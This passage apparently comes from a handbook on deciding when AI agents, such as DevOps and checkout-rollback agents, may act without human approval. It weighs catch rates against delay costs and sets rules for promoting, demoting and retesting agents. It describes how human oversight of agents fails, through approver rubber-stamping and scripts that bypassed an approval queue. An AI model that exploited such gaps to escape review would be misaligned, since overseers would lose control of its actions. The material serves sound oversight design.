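Here p is the chance that a proposal is harmful, c is the share of harmful proposals the approver catches, and H is the harm one harmful proposal would do. Such comparisons predate language models. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz weighed automatic action against the burden of interrupting someone, the value of asking and the option of waiting.

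Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful and each of those would cost $100,000. An approver with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers saves an average of $136 per proposal, and one who catches half saves $500. These figures are illustrative, and few teams could say with much confidence how often their own agent proposes harmful actions or how much each would cost.

To estimate what approval costs, suppose a checkout outage costs $20 a minute, a review takes $10 of the engineer's time, and the engineer wrongly refuses 10% of good proposals, prolonging the outage by 15 minutes each time. If the engineer answers within two minutes, approval costs about $80 per proposal ($40 for the delay, $10 for the review and $30 for wrong refusals), so it is worthwhile at either catch rate. If the engineer is asleep and takes 20 minutes, approval costs $440 and is worthwhile only at the higher catch rate,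 which is optimistic for someone who has just woken up.

The same method gives different answers for different classes, with p at 1% and c at 50% throughout:

| Action | H | Saving from approval | Cost of approval | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one checkout server in twenty | $500 | $2.50 | $13 | Automatic |
| Roll back all of checkout, approver at work | $100,000 | $500 | $80 | Approval |
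| The same rollback, approver asleep | $100,000 | $500 | $440 | Approval, narrowly |
| Delete old order records, no urgency | $5 million | $25,000 | $10 | Approval, if the agent needs to delete at all |

If a guard checks proposals first, p should be the chance that a harmful proposal gets past the guard. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the automatic check would have allowed. At that rate, adding an approver after the check would save less than $6 per proposal, unless recognizing the danger required local knowledge.

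*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar comparison to calculate the best share of actions to review. Its model assumes that unreviewed errors lead to further errors, so harm grows faster than the share of unreviewed actions. In its example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, and total cost is lowest when about a fifth of actions are reviewed. But the formula counts no harm from reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught every error. It also doesn't show which actions to review.

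### Reversibility and unknown harm

H depends heavily on whether the team can undo the action. If a reliable undo cut the harm from a bad rollback to $2,000, an approver who caught half of the bad ones would save only $10 per proposal. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two mistakes that might be equally likely, opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person, of which only the second is hard to undo.

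*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. These conditions can stop holding as time passes. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased edits made after the agent's. A wrong price in an online shop is easy to correct in the first minute, but by evening customers have paid it.

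First guesses about reversibility may be too optimistic. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale that runs from actions with nothing to undo through to irreversible ones. When Sufi re-rated 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 ratings stayed the same, 67 moved toward irreversible and 6 moved the other way.

H may also be unknown. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful rollbacks cost $1,000 and the other one costs $10 million. The average is about $101,000, but a team that has seen 20 harmful rollbacks has an 82% chance of having seen only $1,000 ones. In that case, it would set H at $1,000 and drop approval. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore adds a cap on the probability of a severe loss, regardless of the average. The team still has to estimate the probability of a rare event, but the cap requires it to consider the worst case.

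### The case for keeping approval

An approver may have information that the agent and its guards lack, such as that another team is halfway through a database migration. This matters most in unfamiliar situations that no rule covers. But approvers also have the least experience with those situations, and the requests may arrive among dozens of routine ones. A team could send only the unusual proposals to a person, as Google's gateway does when it detects high risk. Software would then have to detect what is unusual, and it would miss a strange situation with normal readings.

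Accountability is another reason for requiring approval. When a rollback goes wrong, customers and regulators will want someone to answer for it, and an approval log shows who approved it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that it makes sense to hold that person responsible only if they could have changed the outcome. Its author once built an approval queue and later found that some scripts bypassed it when a component was missing. The handbook also cites Green (2022), which compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required. A named owner who sets the limits for a class of action and can withdraw its mode may provide better accountability than a tired engineer clicking to approve.

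Where harm is permanent, H is very large, which raises both the apparent value of approval and the expected loss from harmful proposals the approver misses. In the deletion example, an approver who catches half of the harmful proposals still leaves an expected loss of $25,000 per proposal, while taking away the agent's permission to delete removes the risk from that agent. If the agent needs the permission, the handbook recommends requiring approval indefinitely, however many deletions have gone well.

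### The case for automation

Delay is the easiest drawback of human approval to measure, and it affects every proposal, good or bad. How much it matters varies greatly between actions. A cleanup of old log files can wait until morning with almost no harm. Delay is therefore a good reason to automate urgent actions that are easy to undo, but not to automate everything an agent does.

Approval takes people's time, and it becomes less effective as they tire. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line code review to become rubber-stamping as AI multiplies the amount of code, and want people to review designs and policies instead. Hsu and colleagues classify agents by what approvers do in practice. If the log shows that approvers accept requests reflexively, they place the agent in a more autonomous tier, regardless of its settings.

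Fatigue can also be a reason to improve approval. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, the most informative prompt raised the catch rate from 45% to 76% and wrongful refusals from 8% to 14%. With the values in the rollback example, that would save about $308 more per proposal and add about $18 in wrongful refusals. Better evidence can reduce both missed harm and wrongful refusals. When Wu and colleagues gave the model that approves commands in Caper more of the conversation, it let less harm through but blocked more harmless tasks. When they instead showed it a command's observed effects, harm fell to 1% and it blocked no harmless tasks.

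The volume of reviews is a harder problem. According to Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review, so people can review on a large scale. According to the handbook, however, the published account of Stripe's system doesn't measure how thorough those reviews are.

Sorting actions by risk doesn't always reduce the number of approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility gate to 1,209 recorded harmless runs. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing. But in 29 recorded attacks, the gate would have stopped every harmful action for approval, while the simple rule would have stopped 18.

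### Published rules for promotion

Microsoft has the simplest rule. A team starts Azure SRE Agent in Review mode, watches its recommendations for two to four weeks, and switches the patterns it always approves to Autonomous. But the setting applies to an incident response plan or a scheduled task, not to individual actions. If a memory alarm has led only to restarts, switching the alarm's plan to Autonomous could let the agent try a rollback without approval next time, unless the agent's permissions or other rules prevent it.

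Google's progressive authorization starts agents at L2, with human approval. They reach L3 in a given scenario only after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against Gold answers, which experts have verified. This largely avoids selection by the approver, because an incident can have a Gold answer whether or not anyone approved the agent's proposal. The success rate still measures agreement with people more than outcomes, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the required rate or number of incidents.

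Zhao and colleagues would begin with a frequent, reversible action that software can test, and remove approval only after repeated observe-only and canary evidence. Before each increase in authority, they ask six questions:

| Question | Possible answer for checkout rollbacks |
|---|---|
| Which components and time ranges support each claim? | Memory readings from all 20 servers since version 42 |
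| Which tools can the agent call? | Log search and rollback |
| Which calls change the system? | Rollback |
| How does the agent express doubt or decline to act? | It lists rival causes and hands over if it can't rule them out |
| What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback? | Test payments succeed; high error rates reverse the change |
| Which level of testing supports the request? | Two months in observe-only mode, no canary |

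The last answer would rule out promotion. The questions are good at exposing gaps like this one, but they don't include a pass mark.

*When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval*, a 2026 article by Bala Priya C, suggests a threshold of about 95% of proposals approved without changes. According to the handbook, no measurement supports that number. Counting only unchanged approvals is still sensible, and PagerDuty, which makes on-call software, tracks the same rate for its agents' code changes. If an engineer approves every database query but first corrects its time window, the overall approval rate is 100% even though the agent would get every query wrong on its own.

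*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires a low correction rate, an improvement over an earlier period, and a person's authorization. Read literally, the improvement requirement would hold back an agent that never needed correcting, because its correction rate couldn't fall any further.

### Sixty approvals in a row

Suppose an agent proposes 60 checkout rollbacks in four weeks, the approver accepts them all, and none does harm. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be near 5%, the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. Many patterns will occur less often than these rollbacks, and after five harmless runs the upper limit is 45%.

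Microsoft's rule is based on approvals, with no mention of outcomes, so it is sensitive to approver fatigue. The least careful approvers are likely to promote the agent soonest. If 5% of proposals are bad, an approver who catches every bad one has only a 5% chance of accepting 60 in a row. The chance rises to 22% for an approver who catches half, and to 66% for one with the testers' 13.6% catch rate.

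Choosing patterns after seeing their approval records adds to the problem. If a team looks back at 20 patterns with ten proposals each, and 5% of all proposals are bad, even a perfect approver would have accepted every proposal in about 12 of the patterns, because those happened to contain no bad ones. The approver's refusals matter too, because the agent would carry out similar proposals once approval was removed.

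The cost rule gives a better idea of how long the record should be. If approval costs K per proposal, automatic execution is cheaper when p is below K / (c × H). Since n harmless runs show only that p is below about 3/n, the team needs

n > 3 × c × H / K

With a catch rate of 50%, that is about 58 runs for restarting one server, 1,875 for rolling back checkout with an approver at work, and 750,000 for deleting order records. Four weeks might be enough for the restart, but no realistic record would be enough for the deletion.

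The required number of rollbacks is lower when the approver is careless, because removing that approver loses little. At a catch rate of 13.6%, 510 rollbacks would be enough. But this shows only that automation is better than careless approval. If neither is acceptable, the team should improve the approval step or return the agent to observe-only mode.

### Evidence for promotion

A team should define success and harm for a class of action before it starts counting them, and it should record every proposal, including those that didn't run. The team also needs to know what share of wrong proposals the approver catches. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting wrong proposals, and Weber and Taneja recommend similar checks.

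Combining all this into one trust score would be a mistake. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent that has qualified to make small trades in a few liquid instruments but still may not borrow or transfer funds. Under the paper's rules, expired evidence can't support a promotion, and a sandbox result counts only if someone has established the conditions under which it applies to the live system.

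A person should then authorize the change, preferably to canary-automatic mode first. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent for scientific computing that may edit files in the user's own workflow folders but still needs approval to submit any job. Its developers would consider letting it resubmit repaired jobs without approval once the record shows that it can do so reliably without correction.

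### Triggers for demotion

Demotion can be quicker than promotion because a mistaken demotion usually causes only some delay. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), increasing an agent's autonomy requires authorization, but reducing it does not.

One serious accident should be enough to trigger a demotion. Minor failures need a threshold that chance alone will rarely reach. If 2% of restarts normally fail, a team could demote the agent when at least 4 of its last 50 have failed. In any given 50 restarts, that would happen about 2% of the time at the normal failure rate, and about 75% of the time if the rate had risen to 10%.

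Zhao and colleagues also recommend watching for increases in human overrides and rollbacks, and for incidents outside the approved range. If unsupported actions increase or the monitoring data changes, they would return the agent to observe-only mode until it passes replay and canary tests again. This is safer than automatically switching to human approval, which may not help if the approvers are asleep or no longer read the requests.

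Reviewers' behavior can also trigger a change of mode. *Making Agents More Consistent* proposes suspending new unattended work when reviewers approve within seconds, never open the evidence and have refused nothing for a quarter. A waiting period before the next promotion would keep an agent from switching back and forth between modes.

### What a new version invalidates

A promotion applies only to the configuration whose results justified it. Hsu and colleagues recommend listing in advance which changes void the evidence for a promotion, which require a partial retest and which have no effect. AWS classes new models, new categories of tools, changes to guards and increases in autonomy as high-risk. Each requires automated tests, then approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

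The cost rule helps show what a team needs to measure again:

| What changed | Estimate in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompts or memory | p, for every class of action | Replay, then observe-only operation, then approval |
| Rollback tool | p and H, for actions that use it | Dry runs and undo tests in a sandbox |
| Credentials | H | The estimate of the worst case |
| Guard | p for proposals that pass it | Paired harmless and dangerous requests |
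| Approvers or their workload | c | Planted wrong proposals |

Starting from zero after every model change would often make promotion impossible. A team that changed models every three months would need about 21 harmless rollbacks a day to reach 1,875 before the next change. It could keep some of the old evidence by running both models on the same stored incidents. Where the new model proposes exactly the same change, the old outcome is still informative, so the team can focus new tests on the incidents where the models differ.
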